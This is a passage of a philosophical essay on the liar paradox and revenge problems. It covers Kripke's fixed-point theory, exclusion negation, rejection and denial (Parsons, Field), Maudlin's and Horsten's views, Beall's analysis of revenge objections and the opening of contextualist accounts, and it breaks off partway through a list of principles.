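A gap theorist wants to say that λ is neither true nor false, and λ does have the value ½ in every fixed point, but she cannot truly say so in the language the construction interprets. "λ is not true" is λ itself, so it has the value ½ too. If any sentence A has the value ½, then so does "A is true", and therefore so does "A is not true". Kripke noticed this in the case of k. The learner never calls k true, but he cannot report this by saying "k is not true", because his rule allows him to deny that k is true only when he would deny k.

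Using the longer phrase "neither true nor false" does not help. With transparent truth, "A is neither true nor false" reduces to "not A and not not A", and so to "not A and A". Calling any sentence neither, including λ, is therefore equivalent to calling it both. In K3 a contradiction never has the value 1, so no sentence of the language truly attributes a gap to anything. "Some sentence is neither true nor false" has the value ½ in every fixed point, because the instance for λ always has the value ½ and no instance has the value 1. "Every sentence is either true or false" also has the value ½. Lui therefore warns against reading ½ as "neither true nor false" if those words contain the language's own truth predicate. The description of λ as a gap belongs to the mathematics of the model.

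A different monotone scheme can make this worse. Van Fraassen's supervaluation gives a sentence the value 1 if it is classically true however one fills in the undecided cases of "true". All classical logical truths then have the value 1, including "λ is true or λ is not true". Kripke also considered a version that allows only fillings in which the true sentences form a consistent set containing, for each sentence, either it or its negation. In the least fixed point of that version, "For every sentence, either it or its negation is true" has the value 1. Yet in every fixed point both λ and its negation lack a value. The language thus contains a true sentence that appears to deny that there are gaps, while the metalanguage, in which Kripke describes the construction, implies that there are some. He remarked that one must interpret the sentence with caution.

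### What happens with exclusion negation

Adding exclusion negation, which maps ½ to 1, would let speakers truly say that λ is not true. But it would also let them form a sentence μ that uses exclusion negation to deny its own truth, and the construction never settles on a value for μ.

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where μ is | in neither set | extension | anti-extension | extension |
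| Value of "μ is true" | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Value of μ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sentence μ is the exclusion negation of "μ is true". At stage 0 "μ is true" is undecided, so μ has value 1. This puts μ into the extension at stage 1, where "μ is true" has value 1 and μ has value 0. So μ moves to the anti-extension at stage 2 and returns to the extension at stage 3. At stage ω the rule for collecting earlier results fails because it would put μ into both sets.

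Monotonicity fails at the first step. The value of "μ is true" goes from ½ to 1, which fills a gap, but the value of its exclusion negation changes from 1 to 0. Starting from other sets cannot help, because μ cannot have any of the three values in a fixed point.

The same problem arises for an operator meaning "it is determinately true that", which gives value 1 when A has value 1 and value 0 otherwise. If A changes from a gap to 1, "it is determinately true that A" changes from 0 to 1, so this operator is not monotone either. Lui shows that a sentence equivalent to "This sentence is not determinately true" cannot have any of the three values. He also uses the operator to define exclusion negation and an operator for "it is a gap whether". Any one of the three notions is enough to define the other two, so Kripke cannot admit one without the others.

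### Kripke's defence

Kripke did not claim to have given a universal language, in which people can say everything that can be said, and he doubted that anyone could. He carried out the construction in set theory, not in the language that it interprets. Liar sentences are not true, in the sense that the construction never makes them true, but his treatment of negation and truth prevents speakers of that language from saying so. To say it, they must ascend to a metalanguage. Kripke called this a possible weakness of the theory and wrote that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us."

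In a footnote, Kripke defended leaving notions such as "grounded" and "paradoxical" to the metalanguage. Unlike truth, he argued, they do not occur in natural language until philosophers reflect on its semantics. His models describe natural language before that reflection, a stage that continues in the daily life of people who are not philosophers. The sense in which a liar sentence is "not true" also belongs to a later stage, when speakers think about how the process works.

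The strength of the defence depends on what the objection requires. As Beall formulates the usual charge, Kripke's language stays consistent only because it cannot express certain things that English can. Beall adds that finding an inexpressible notion is easy, but showing that it matters is much harder. For instance, "not true in the model" is a notion from classical set theory that the model was never meant to represent. An objector has to find a notion that ordinary speakers have and that the model ought to capture.

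Kripke's answer is convincing for "grounded" and "paradoxical". The definition of "paradoxical" refers to every fixed point of a set-theoretic operation, and people talk about truth without any such concept.

"Not true" is a harder case, because it consists of two everyday words. Someone who agrees that "The present king of France is bald" fails to make a statement will very likely say that it is therefore not true, without knowing anything about fixed points. Kripke recognized this as an "alternate intuition", on which "A is true" is false when A has a gap. He thought that it arises only after reflection on the process behind the learner's rule, and that one could defend the priority of that rule philosophically, though the paper does not develop the defence. But the king-of-France judgment seems to need no such reflection. Kripke's construction even lets speakers truly say that things other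 than sentences are not true, since it puts them in the anti-extension. Beall notes that this placement is a matter of convenience, but it is still odd that speakers can truly say this of a chair and not of a sentence that fails to make a statement.

Even if the judgment belongs to a later stage, people speak a language at that stage too, and Kripke wrote his paper in it. In the same footnote he says that this metalanguage can be regarded as having no truth-value gaps. By Tarski's theorem, such a language cannot contain its own truth predicate. Letting speakers at the later stage count everything outside the extension of "true" as not true does not help either. Kripke described this change, known as closing off, and observed that "true" then expresses truth for the language as it was before the change, so truth for the new language again requires a metalanguage.

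*Truth and the Liar Paradox* (Weaver 2011) makes the same point with the sentence "This sentence does not evaluate as true at any stage of Kripke's construction." Speakers need a language rich enough to describe the construction to formulate this sentence, but they can then prove it. If it evaluated as true at some stage, what it says would hold, so it would not evaluate as true at any stage. It therefore never evaluates as true, which is what it says. Kripke's truth predicate never applies to the sentence, even though speakers can prove it.

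Others have given a bolder defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vann McGee, Terence Parsons and Scott Soames have in effect held that the liar's failure to be true is a further fact, which a truth predicate need not express. This is plausible if "true" exists only to let people endorse and generalize, since Kripke's predicate largely serves those purposes. But it gives up the hope of explaining in our own words what is wrong with λ, which was part of the gap reply's appeal.

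Kripke's defence therefore answers the objection for his technical vocabulary but not for "not true". This does not undermine his aims, which were modest. He said that he did not regard his proposal as the solution to the paradoxes, and he asked readers to judge it by its mathematical fertility and its fit with many, though not all, intuitions. But it is incomplete as an account of a language in which speakers can say what is wrong with λ. Someone who wants to treat it as a theory of her own language cannot assert that λ is not true, and must find a way of rejecting λ other than asserting its negation.

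## Rejecting a sentence without asserting its negation

Frege argued in "Negation" (1919) that there is only one kind of judgment. On his view, to reject the claim that the accused was in Rome is to accept that the accused was not in Rome. If he was right, a gap theorist who rejects "λ is true" thereby accepts "λ is not true", which is λ itself. Terence Parsons disagreed in "Assertion, Denial, and the Liar Paradox" (1984). He treated rejection as a separate attitude, which a speaker expresses by denying a sentence, and held that denying a sentence need not amount to asserting its negation.

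Suppose someone says that Paul Bunyan, the giant lumberjack of American folklore, is bald. A listener who thinks that claims about Bunyan's hair are neither true nor false might answer "Paul Bunyan is *not* bald". She is only rejecting the claim, since she thinks its negation isn't true either. Parsons noticed that all of Frege's examples were sentences with truth values, for which rejecting a sentence and accepting its negation go together.

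The gap theorist can use "not" in the same way. When she says that λ is not true, she denies "λ is true" without asserting λ. She can also deny λ. Frege would consider it contradictory to deny both a sentence and its negation, but for Parsons this is the right response to a gap. The one rule common to all theories of rejection is that nobody can rationally accept and reject the same sentence.

Parsons's proposal also explains the ordinary judgment that "The present king of France is bald" is not true. On his account, the emphatic "not" only signals rejection, though it sounds like exclusion negation. He also claimed that no language like ours contains exclusion negation. Exclusion negation has a truth table, but that does not guarantee that any word can behave as the table requires. Sentences like μ suggest that no word can unless we give up some very plausible principles.

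In *Understanding Truth* (1999), Scott Soames defended a similar view of the liar, on which "true" is only partially defined. Wright (2012), in *The pain of rejection, the sweetness of revenge*, gives an example of partial definition, though he doubts that ordinary vague words work this way. Suppose the only rules for "pearl" are that anything with a certain composition and appearance that forms naturally in an oyster is a pearl, and that anything without that composition or appearance is not. These rules leave artificial pearls undecided, so a speaker who knows only the rules should reject both "This is a pearl" and "This is not a pearl" when shown an artificial one. Soames holds that the rules for "true" leave λ undecided in the same way.

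The main limitation of denial is that it applies only to whole utterances. In "If λ is not true, then Kripke's theory leaves something out", the speaker only supposes that λ is not true, so her "not" does not express denial. Frege used conditionals like this to show that negation can be part of what a sentence means, and Parsons agreed that it often is. So the gap theorist can reject "λ is true" by saying "λ is not true", but she cannot use that denial as a hypothesis. Likewise, she can reject "Every sentence is true or false" but cannot assert that it has a counterexample.

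A theory of this kind therefore has to specify which sentences to reject as well as which to accept. A classical theory doesn't have to specify them separately, since it rejects exactly the negations of what it accepts. Greg Restall's *Assertion, Denial, Accepting, Rejecting, Symmetry and Paradox* (2015) points out that glut theorists have the opposite problem to gap theorists. Gap theorists make denials that they can't express by asserting a negation, while glut theorists such as Priest accept some negations without denying the sentences negated.

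### Field's degrees of belief

Hartry Field described acceptance and rejection in terms of degrees of belief, which are numbers from 0 to 1. Accepting a sentence means believing it to a degree above some high threshold, such as 0.95, and rejecting it means believing it to a degree below the corresponding low threshold, here 0.05. In ordinary probability theory the degrees for A and "not A" add up to 1, so anyone who rejects A accepts "not A". Field allows them to add up to less than 1, so someone can reject A without accepting "not A".

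The idea also applies outside the paradoxes. Field's *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* begins with cases such as whether "rich" applies to certain moderately rich people. Someone who thinks this question has no determinate answer can have a low degree of belief in both "He is rich" and "He is not rich". By contrast, someone who has tossed a coin and not yet looked at it has a degree of belief of ½ in heads and ½ in not heads. A sum below 1 therefore distinguishes the view that a question has no determinate answer from ignorance of the answer.

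For λ the two degrees are as low as they can be:

1. Given transparent truth, λ is equivalent to "not λ".
2. So λ implies both λ and "not λ", and hence the contradiction "λ and not λ". "Not λ" implies the same contradiction.
3. Nobody should believe a sentence to a higher degree than something it implies, and everybody should believe a contradiction to degree 0.
4. So λ and "not λ" both get degree 0, and their sum is 0.

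Field gives degree of belief 0 to both the liar sentence λ and its negation. Under the ordinary rule, the degrees of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so λ and "not λ", which are equivalent, would each get ½. In Field's theory, the degree of "A or B" is the degree of A plus the degree of B, minus the degree of "A and B", so "λ or not λ" also gets degree 0. Field rejects this instance of excluded middle, but he does not accept its negation, which is equivalent to "λ and not λ".

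### The reason for rejecting λ

Rejecting λ does not by itself block the paradox. As Wright observes, the derivations begin by supposing that λ is true, and people can suppose what they reject. Paracomplete theorists still need their restrictions on logic, and with those in place they can reject λ.

Wright's main target is Mark Richard, who described rejection as a way of "stating the facts" without asserting anything. Wright asks which fact a person states by rejecting λ. If it is the fact that λ is neither true nor false, anyone who states it is committed to asserting λ. If nobody can assert the fact, it is unclear how it could justify the rejection, or how Richard could claim to have proved it. Parsons has the same difficulty because he justifies rejecting λ by saying that it lacks a truth value.

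Field can give a better answer. He rejects λ because it implies a contradiction, and he can show this by deriving one. He does not first have to assert that λ has a gap.

This reason does not cover every paradoxical sentence. Wright's example is "If this sentence is true, then the continuum hypothesis is true". The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. The Curry argument would turn this sentence into a proof of the hypothesis. That is absurd, since nobody can settle a question in set theory so easily, but it is not a contradiction, so a theorist who wants to reject the sentence needs a separate reason.

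### Maudlin's rule of assertion

Unlike Parsons, Tim Maudlin asserts "λ is not true" and concedes that what he has asserted is not true. Lee (2004) sets out the reasoning in *Truth and Paradox*, a review of Maudlin's book of the same name. Maudlin's basic postulate is that all truth and falsity come from the non-semantic world. To find out whether a sentence about truth is true, we look at the sentence it is about, and so on, until we reach a sentence that does not mention truth. For λ, this search only leads back to λ, so Maudlin concludes that λ is ungrounded and therefore neither true nor false.

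He then gives a separate rule for assertion. We may assert that an ungrounded sentence is not true, but we may not assert that it is true or that it is false.

| Step | True? | May we assert it? |
|---|---|---|
| λ is neither true nor false | no (ungrounded) | yes |
| λ is not true | no (ungrounded) | yes |
| "λ is not true" is true | no (ungrounded) | no |
| λ is true | no (ungrounded) | no |

Maudlin regards every step as valid, because for him an inference is valid if it never leads from truth to untruth, and none of these sentences is true. But a valid inference can lead from a sentence we may assert to one we may not. The third step, which uses capture, does this, so we are never permitted to assert both "λ is not true" and "λ is true".

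The rule also lets Maudlin assert generalizations that cannot be asserted in Kripke's theory. Vann McGee notes in *Field's Logic of Truth* that even "Every true sentence is true" is not in Kripke's strong Kleene fixed points. Maudlin can assert it, although he holds that it is ungrounded and so not true.

Maudlin's rules permit him to assert "λ is not true", but in doing so he asserts a sentence and says that this same sentence is not true. Stephanou calls this incoherent, because truth is a basic norm of assertion. Someone who asserts a truth is right, someone who asserts a falsehood is wrong, and anyone who makes an assertion claims to be right. This objection does not depend on the T-schema, so Maudlin cannot answer it by restricting capture.

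The theory also limits the use of the word "true". Maudlin cannot call his own theory true, because its claim that λ is ungrounded is itself ungrounded. A reader who agrees with everything he says about λ cannot endorse it by saying "Everything he says about λ is true". Lee adds that Maudlin has to assert some claims that lead to contradictions, such as the claim that a certain set of inference rules preserves truth. Maudlin thinks it appropriate to assert this, but he derives a contradiction from it by using a sentence that says of itself that it does not follow from the claim by those rules. He thinks it reasonable to accept such results for the sake of clarity and consistency. Lee thinks they are better treated as evidence against the postulate, and this is hard to dispute even if we consider only the inability to endorse the theory by calling it true.

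### Horsten's silence

Leon Horsten defends saying nothing about whether λ is true in *The Tarskian Turn* (2011). He thinks inference rules, not general laws, give the meaning of "true". The rules he favours, which he developed with Volker Halbach, describe Kripke's fixed points from the inside, in a logic without excluded middle. They do not yield λ, its negation, or the claim that λ is neither true nor false, so a speaker who follows them has no verdict on λ to assert, and Horsten sees no need for one.

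Staying silent about λ is weaker than rejecting it, since a person who rejects λ rules out accepting it. Beall says that a quietist of this general kind avoids revenge only by declining to engage with it, and offers no clear account of truth or the paradoxes. That is too harsh on Horsten, who does offer a theory of truth. But his theory also doesn't settle whether it rained in Rome on a given day, so the fact that it doesn't settle λ does not explain what is wrong with λ.

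### Sentences about the attitude itself

These proposals classify λ using rejection, permission to assert, or silence instead of "not true". There are liar-like sentences about each of the three.

Parsons considered the sentence "I do not assert this very sentence". It is true if the speaker does not assert it and false if she does, so she can never assert it truly. Parsons compared it to "Nobody is alive", which is also false whenever anybody asserts it. He saw nothing paradoxical in either sentence, because whether someone has asserted something is an ordinary fact.

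He treated "I deny this very sentence" in the same way. If the speaker denies it, she has denied a truth. If she does not, it is merely false. Thomas Brouwer, in *A Paradox of Rejection*, derives a real difficulty by replacing the act of denial with the attitude of rejection and considering a person who knows her own mind. She accepts that she has an attitude if and only if she has it, and she rejects the claim that she has it if she lacks it. Let R be the sentence "I reject R".

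1. Suppose that she accepts R. She then accepts that she rejects R, so she does reject it. She both accepts and rejects R.
2. Suppose that she rejects R. She then accepts that she rejects R, which is to accept R. Again she does both.
3. Suppose that she does neither. Since she does not reject R, she rejects the claim that she rejects R. That claim is R, so she rejects R after all, and line 2 applies.

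She therefore ends up both accepting and rejecting R, which is irrational. The argument does not use the word "true". For a similar paradox, Michael Caie proposed that a rational person's attitude is indeterminate. Brouwer replies with R\*, "I determinately reject R\*". If the person's attitude to R\* is indeterminate, she does not determinately reject it. Because she knows her own mind, she determinately rejects the claim that she determinately rejects R\*, and this claim is R\* itself.

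Maudlin's theory has trouble with "Nobody may assert this sentence", where "may" refers to his rules for assertion. If the rules permit asserting it, they permit asserting a falsehood, and if they forbid asserting it, they forbid asserting a truth. Maudlin admits he cannot avoid this, but writes that "defeat is not dishonor when it is logically unavoidable" (quoted in Lee).

Priest's example, a variant of a paradox due to Greg Littmann, concerns rationality. Let *p* be the sentence "It is irrational to accept *p*".

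1. Suppose that someone accepts *p*. She accepts a sentence while also accepting that it is irrational to accept it, and that is irrational.
2. So it is irrational to accept *p*.
3. Line 2 is *p*. We have now proved *p*, and one ought to accept what one has proved.
4. So one ought to accept *p*, and one ought not to.

Brouwer suggests that a person could escape by rejecting *p* without believing that she ought to reject it. But a theorist who recommends rejection wants to call it the right response, and Wright constructs a paradox for her from the sentence W, "One should reject W, or one should properly deny W". A denial is proper if it is appropriate because the sentence is false. If she thinks she should accept W, she has to accept that she should reject or properly deny it instead. If she thinks she should reject or properly deny W, she thinks one half of W is correct, and so she should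 accept W. Richard responds to such cases by introducing a further kind of rejection, but a new version of W can mention that kind too.

### Conflicts between norms and contradictions

The results about R and about Maudlin's rules are not contradictions, since we can consistently describe a person who both accepts and rejects R, and consistently state that no set of rules permits the assertion of every truth and of no falsehood. In Priest's example, "One ought to accept *p*, and one ought not to" is a conflict of obligations, like that of a person who has made two promises she cannot both keep. It becomes a contradiction if one may do whatever one ought to do, since "one may accept *p*" means that it is not the case that one ought not to accept *p*. Priest accepts contradictions about what is rational. Anyone who does not has to allow that some obligations conflict and that people sometimes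 cannot avoid doing wrong. Brouwer allows this and adds that unavoidable wrongs are blameless.

In classical logic, a contradiction about truth is much worse than accepting and rejecting the same sentence, because a contradiction implies every sentence (explosion). Brouwer tries to construct a similar explosion for attitudes. Suppose that whoever rejects a sentence ought to accept its negation. Then someone who accepts and rejects R ought to accept "not R" as well, and R and "not R" together imply every sentence. If she also ought not to reject anything implied by what she accepts, she may not reject anything. But Parsons and Field deny the first assumption, so for them the problem is limited to R and sentences like it.

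A conflict between norms is the lesser problem, but it still matters for these theories. Parsons and Field replace the claim that λ is not true with advice about what attitude to take toward λ, and no one can follow that advice consistently for W. The conflict is more serious for Maudlin, because he replaced truth with his rules as the standard for his own assertions. On his own account, those rules must permit a falsehood or forbid a truth.

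## What a revenge problem is and when it counts as an objection

Exclusion negation gives rise to μ, determinate rejection to R\*, and the norm of proper denial to W. In each case, a proposal for dealing with paradoxical sentences can be used to construct another one. Beall describes the general pattern by inventing a category for liars. Call it X, and suppose a theorist says that λ is X.

If being X implies not being true, the old paradox returns at once, just as it does for gaps. Suppose, then, that being X does not imply this. The theorist can now consistently say that λ is X, but her language contains the word "X", and so it also contains a sentence β (beta):

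β is not true or β is X.

Assume that every sentence is true, not true or X.

1. If β is not true, then β holds, since that is its first half. By capture β is true, so it is both true and not true.
2. If β is X, then β holds because of its second half. By capture it is true, so it is both true and X.
3. If β is true, then by release it is not true or X. Again it is either both true and not true, or both true and X.

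The only consistent option is that β is both true and X. That may be tolerable if X is a harmless label. But a theorist usually introduces X to mark a defect that gives us a reason to reject λ, and then she has to reject β as well, even though she calls it true.

A revenge problem is a new liar-like paradox built from a notion that a theory uses, or seems to need, to classify the liar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the notion may be only implicit in the theory and that the new paradox should be as hard to solve as the original. It recommends Julien Murzi and Chris Scambler's chapter in *The Liar Paradox* (edited by Rossi, 2026) as an introductory overview.

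Beall distinguishes the revenge phenomenon from the revenge objection. He thinks the phenomenon is just the liar paradox again, and that its return shows how hard the paradox is to get rid of. The objection is a charge against a particular theory. Critics make it so often that, as Beall remarks, many theories of truth would face few known objections without it. Whether the charge succeeds depends on more than the existence of a new paradox.

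### Direct and second-order revenge

In *Revenge and Context*, Keith Simmons calls it direct revenge when the original sentence causes the trouble again, as λ does when we call it pathological and conclude that it is not true. Second-order revenge uses a notion that the theory introduces. For example, Kripke's theory introduces "ungrounded", so we can write "This sentence is false or ungrounded".

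Direct revenge also affects notions other than truth. Suppose the board in room 102 has three expressions on it: "pi", "six", and "the sum of the numbers that the expressions on the board in room 102 denote". If the third denoted a number *k*, then *k* would equal π + 6 + *k*, which is impossible. So it denotes nothing. But the other two expressions denote π and 6, so the sum of the numbers that the expressions on the board in room 102 denote is π + 6. In stating this conclusion, we use the same words as the third expression, and here they do denote a number.

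Simmons finds the same thing in a version of Russell's paradox. Call an extension with just one member a unit extension. The board in room 103 has two predicates on it, "moon of the Earth" and "unit extension of a predicate on the board in room 103". The extension of "moon of the Earth" has one member, so it belongs to the extension of the second predicate. If the second extension also belonged to itself, it would have two members and so would not be a unit extension. If it did not, it would have one member and so would belong to itself. The second predicate therefore has no extension. It follows that the only unit extension of a predicate on the board in room 103 is that of "moon of the Earth". But the words of the second predicate, as used in this conclusion, do seem to have an extension.

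Simmons's example looks like the strengthened version of Russell's paradox that Glanzberg said nobody had found, but it concerns the extensions of ordinary English predicates, whereas Glanzberg was discussing sets. A set theorist can call R a proper class, but ordinary English has no ready-made second notion corresponding to classes.

Simmons also presents second-order revenge as a dilemma. Theorists usually claim that their notions are natural, since an artificial solution would have little to do with what people mean by "true". If "neither true nor false" is an everyday notion, then so is "false or neither", which amounts to "not true", and the theory should have handled it from the start. If the notion is not an everyday one but is still natural enough, the theory leaves out a concept we can evidently understand, which Simmons counts as a significant failure.

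### An operator that some languages cannot have

Some notions cannot be added to a language without disaster, whatever anyone thinks of them. Beall proves a simple result of this kind. Suppose that a language has capture, release and reasoning by cases. Then, unless every sentence follows, it has no operator Φ (phi) that meets both of these conditions for every sentence A:

- Exhaustion: "A or ΦA" always holds.
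- Exclusion: A and ΦA together imply every sentence.

Suppose that there is such an operator. By the usual methods of self-reference, let θ (theta) be the sentence Φ(θ is true).

1. By exhaustion, θ is true or Φ(θ is true).
2. Suppose that θ is true. Release gives θ, which is the sentence Φ(θ is true). By exclusion, every sentence follows.
3. Suppose that Φ(θ is true). This is θ itself, so by capture θ is true. By exclusion, every sentence follows.
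4. Reasoning by cases, every sentence follows.

Classical negation meets both conditions, by excluded middle and explosion, so the argument by cases about λ is an instance of this proof. But the result doesn't depend on Φ being a kind of negation or being read as one.

Each family of theories avoids the result differently. Negation in K3 fails exhaustion. Negation in LP fails exclusion, which is why critics ask whether Priest can express that a sentence is only true. Van Fraassen's negation meets both conditions, but he restricts reasoning by cases. Classical theorists also have such a negation, but they give up capture or release. The proof also relies on the structural rules, so logicians who restrict those rules can reject it. In Ripley's theory, negation meets both conditions, and capture and release also hold.

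All parties can accept the result. They disagree about whether English has such an operator.

### Three recipes for a revenge objection

To give a formal theory of truth, a theorist constructs a model language, a formal language with a truth predicate and an exactly specified interpretation. She describes it in a metalanguage, usually classical set theory, which is part of English. She then claims that "true" in English behaves, in certain respects, like the truth predicate of the model language. The critic replies that if the model language is consistent only because it leaves out things English can express, it cannot explain how English stays consistent.

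Beall distinguishes three recipes for this objection, without claiming that there are no others. They differ in where the critic finds the missing notion.

1. The critic takes a notion that the theorist uses in the metalanguage to classify sentences of the model language. Kripke classifies λ as ungrounded. If his model language contained that notion, it would contain "This sentence is false or ungrounded". If this sentence is true, it is false or ungrounded, and no true sentence is either. If it is false or ungrounded, then it is true.
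2. The critic takes a notion that the metalanguage can express, whether or not the theorist classifies anything with it. Tarski's hierarchy has a separate truth predicate for each level, but anyone who describes the whole hierarchy can also say "true at some level". Weaver considers the sentence "This sentence is not true at any level". Like his sentence about Kripke's stages, it is true at no level, just as it says. No language in the hierarchy can contain this sentence, since the truth predicate one level up would then have to apply to it.
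3. The critic takes a notion that she believes English has, whatever the theorist's metalanguage contains. For example, she may claim that the "not" in "λ is not true" is exclusion negation, which Kripke's language has to leave out.

Beall suspects that most critics follow the last recipe, even when they start from the theorist's own metalanguage. In *Generalised Revenge*, Murzi and Rossi argue more broadly that the main theories that weaken classical logic all produce new paradoxes they cannot block.

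Stated as an argument, the objection has three premises:

1. English can express a certain notion N.
2. The model language cannot express N without contradiction.
3. An adequate model of truth in English must be able to express whatever semantic notions English can express.

Premise 2 is usually a theorem, and nobody disputes it. Premise 3 matters only for theories meant to describe English. It is less of a problem for someone who, like Vann McGee, proposes to replace the ordinary notion of truth with a better one, though Beall points out that McGee wants to stay as close to ordinary language as he can. Defenders of descriptive theories mainly reply either that N is model-relative or that N is incoherent.

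### Notions that belong to the model

A model-relative notion makes sense only for a formal model of a language, while an absolute notion applies to the sentences people actually use. If M is one of Kripke's models, English can express "not true in M", but M's own language cannot. Even so, the English sentence "This sentence is not true in M" is not paradoxical. It is not a sentence of M's language, so it is not true in M, and therefore it is simply true. The defender concludes that the model has left out no paradoxical English notion here.

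Beall calls it "too easy revenge" when a critic shows only that a model language cannot express some notion from its metalanguage. The theorist accepts classical logic for the part of English that contains set theory, so she is entitled to use it when she describes her model. Unsurprisingly, a notion defined this way causes trouble inside a language whose logic is weaker.

Another argument of Beall's helps the defender. Suppose the true sentences of English formed a classical set T, so that every sentence was either in T or not in T. If capture and release held for membership in T, the sentence "This sentence is not in T" would be in T if and only if it was not. Anyone who accepts capture and release should therefore deny that there is such a set. In a model, the truth predicate does have a classical set as its extension, so the model misrepresents English to that extent. Beall compares this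 with idealization in physics, where a model can be illuminating even though it differs from what it represents.

The critic's best answer is that Kripke-style theorists typically use value 1 to define which arguments are valid, and if "value 1" corresponds to nothing in English, it is unclear why this definition correctly identifies the valid English arguments. Priest makes this objection to Field's use of "having value 1".

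The defender can say that the model is only a tool. The theorist constructs it in classical set theory, which nearly everyone takes to be consistent, so it proves that her rules for "true" do not lead to a contradiction, even if "value 1" corresponds to nothing. But many sets of rules are consistent, so the theorist needs some other reason to think that hers govern English. Horsten can offer one, since he holds that rules of inference give the meaning of "true". A theorist whose only argument for her logic is that the model validates it cannot also say that the model's values correspond to nothing.

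The reply also works only for notions that a theorist is willing to treat as purely mathematical. Kripke can treat "ungrounded" this way, but Terence Parsons cannot do the same with "lacks a truth value", because that is his reason for rejecting λ.

### Notions that may be incoherent

The defender can deny premise 1 if a critic claims that English has exclusion negation. She can argue that English has capture, release and reasoning by cases, so by Beall's result it has no operator that is both exhaustive and exclusive. On this view, a critic who thinks she understands such an operator is mistaken.

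The critic will probably point to the truth table for exclusion negation. The table defines a function on the numbers 1, ½ and 0, which gives us an operator on English sentences only if every English sentence has exactly one of three corresponding statuses. But saying that a sentence either has the status "true" or has some other status is an instance of excluded middle, which a paracomplete theorist refuses to accept for λ. A critic who relies on the table therefore assumes what they are trying to prove. Beall warns more generally that the ordinary evidence for an exhaustive and exclusive operator may beg the question against a theorist who thinks the liar paradox gives us reason to distrust it.

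The defender still owes an account of why exclusion negation seems intelligible. Beall suggests two. People may have generalized from normal cases, since "not" is both exhaustive and exclusive for sentences like "Snow is white", and these are nearly all the sentences anyone negates. Or they may have run together several notions, none of which is both exhaustive and exclusive. Parsons's account of denial would fit this second explanation, since on that account no single "not" both covers every sentence we refuse to accept and occurs inside conditionals.

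To answer this, the critic has to show that we need the operator for something. Beall grants that this would settle the debate, but says such arguments are hard to find. We might need the operator for what he calls exhaustive characterization, the ability to say truly, in our own language, that every sentence is true, false or of some further named kind. A theorist who can't say this has clearly left her account of λ unfinished, but she may not need to finish it. Field thinks he doesn't need such a list to explain what is wrong with accepting λ.

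Another weakness in the defence is that Beall's result does not settle what to give up. It shows that the operator cannot coexist with capture, release and reasoning by cases. The defender keeps these and calls the operator incoherent. A classical logician can instead keep the operator, which for him is ordinary negation, and conclude that nothing obeys both capture and release without restriction. Neither can refute the other by citing the result, so the defender needs independent reasons for capture and release, such as our use of "true" to endorse what others have said. She must also show that these outweigh the critic's reasons for claiming to understand "not".

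### Must a language be able to state its own semantics?

Premise 3 often rests on semantic self-sufficiency, the principle that our language can express the notions needed to give its own semantics. If English is self-sufficient, and its semantics resembles that of the model, then English has a notion corresponding to "not true in the model", and the model language ought to have one too.

Tarski took the liar paradox to show that no language can express all of its own semantic notions. Yet in his 1935 monograph on truth he described everyday language as universal, meaning that whatever can be said meaningfully can be said in it. He suspected that this universality was the source of the paradoxes. Universality is different from the ability to express one's own semantics, since a language could have that ability and still have no words for chemistry. But if English is universal, and some language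 can state the semantics of English, then English can state it too.

Matti Eklund discusses self-sufficiency together with a principle he calls weak universality. According to Beall's summary, he argues that common approaches to these principles run into trouble with facts about which languages are possible. Such trouble could arise, for example, with two languages that are both possible. A classical language for arithmetic, without a truth predicate, has a negation that is both exhaustive and exclusive, and Kripke's language has a truth predicate that obeys capture and release. A universal language would have to be able to translate both languages, but by Beall's result no language with reasoning by cases can contain both such a negation and such a truth predicate.

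The defender can reply that the arithmetician applies "not" only to sentences of arithmetic, where Kripke's "not" behaves the same way, so the translation loses nothing. The critic must then claim that the arithmetician's "not" already has a meaning that settles how it applies to every sentence, including λ. This is a much stronger claim than that arithmetic obeys classical logic.

Simmons objects to the usual response, which is to confine terms such as "grounded" and "paradoxical" to a metalanguage. Since we can use these terms, he thinks a theory that cannot accommodate them has failed to deal with semantic paradox in general.

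Beall thinks that both steps of the argument from self-sufficiency need support. The semantics of the model need not resemble the semantics of English. A model assigns truth values under various conditions, but some philosophers deny that meaning consists of truth conditions. If the meaning of a word lies in the rules for using it, someone could state the semantics of English without any notion like "value 1". Whether a language must be able to express its own semantic notions is a further question, and the answer depends on what semantics is.

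Lionel Shapiro (2011), in *Expressibility and the Liar's Revenge*, questions what critics mean when they say that a language cannot express a notion. He argues that revenge relies on a dubious assumption about how words express concepts. Before we consider the liar paradox, it is natural to explain expression in terms of truth. For example, "is prime" expresses the concept of being prime because "7 is prime" is true if and only if 7 is prime, and likewise for other numbers. Shapiro argues that a successful revenge objection would need to explain expression using some notion other than truth.

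In a language with transparent truth and a conditional for which "if A then A" always holds, "λ is not true" is true if and only if λ is not true, since the two sides are intersubstitutable. The phrase "is not true" therefore passes the ordinary test for expressing untruth, even for λ. It fails only a different test, on which "λ is not true" must have value 1 if and only if λ does not have value 1. A critic who uses that test must explain why the meaning of a phrase should depend on which sentences have value 1, when before the paradox everyone would have said that it depends on which sentences are true.

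## Contextual theories: Parsons, Burge, Simmons and Glanzberg

Most of the theories discussed so far classify λ first, and the classification must then be defended against revenge. Contextualists start with the revenge argument, which runs from the conclusion that λ is defective, and so not true, to the conclusion that λ is true after all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contextualists think that both parts of the argument are sound, and that the basic problem of the liar is to explain how both conclusions can be correct.

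Contextualists answer that something changes between the two conclusions. "It is raining" can be false at noon and true at one o'clock, so someone who denies it at noon does not contradict someone who asserts it at one. They hold that whether it is correct to call a sentence true also depends on context. λ is not true in the context where the reasoning begins, but it is true in a later one. This lets them keep classical logic and assert that λ is not true, without a special attitude of rejection. But they have to say what changes and give a reason to believe in the change other than that it removes a contradiction.

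### Propositions and expanding domains

Charles Parsons's 1974 paper, which contains the blackboard example, answers in terms of propositions. "I am cold" may be true when one person says it and false when another does, so truth seems to belong to the claim a speaker makes, which philosophers call a proposition. A sentence is then true in a context if and only if it expresses a proposition there and that proposition is true. The strengthened liar becomes the sentence κ (kappa), "κ does not express a true proposition".

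Murzi and Rossi (2018), in *Reflection Principles and the Liar in Context*, set out the reasoning about κ in a context c. They use three principles:

- If a sentence expresses a proposition in c, that proposition is true if and only if the sentence holds.
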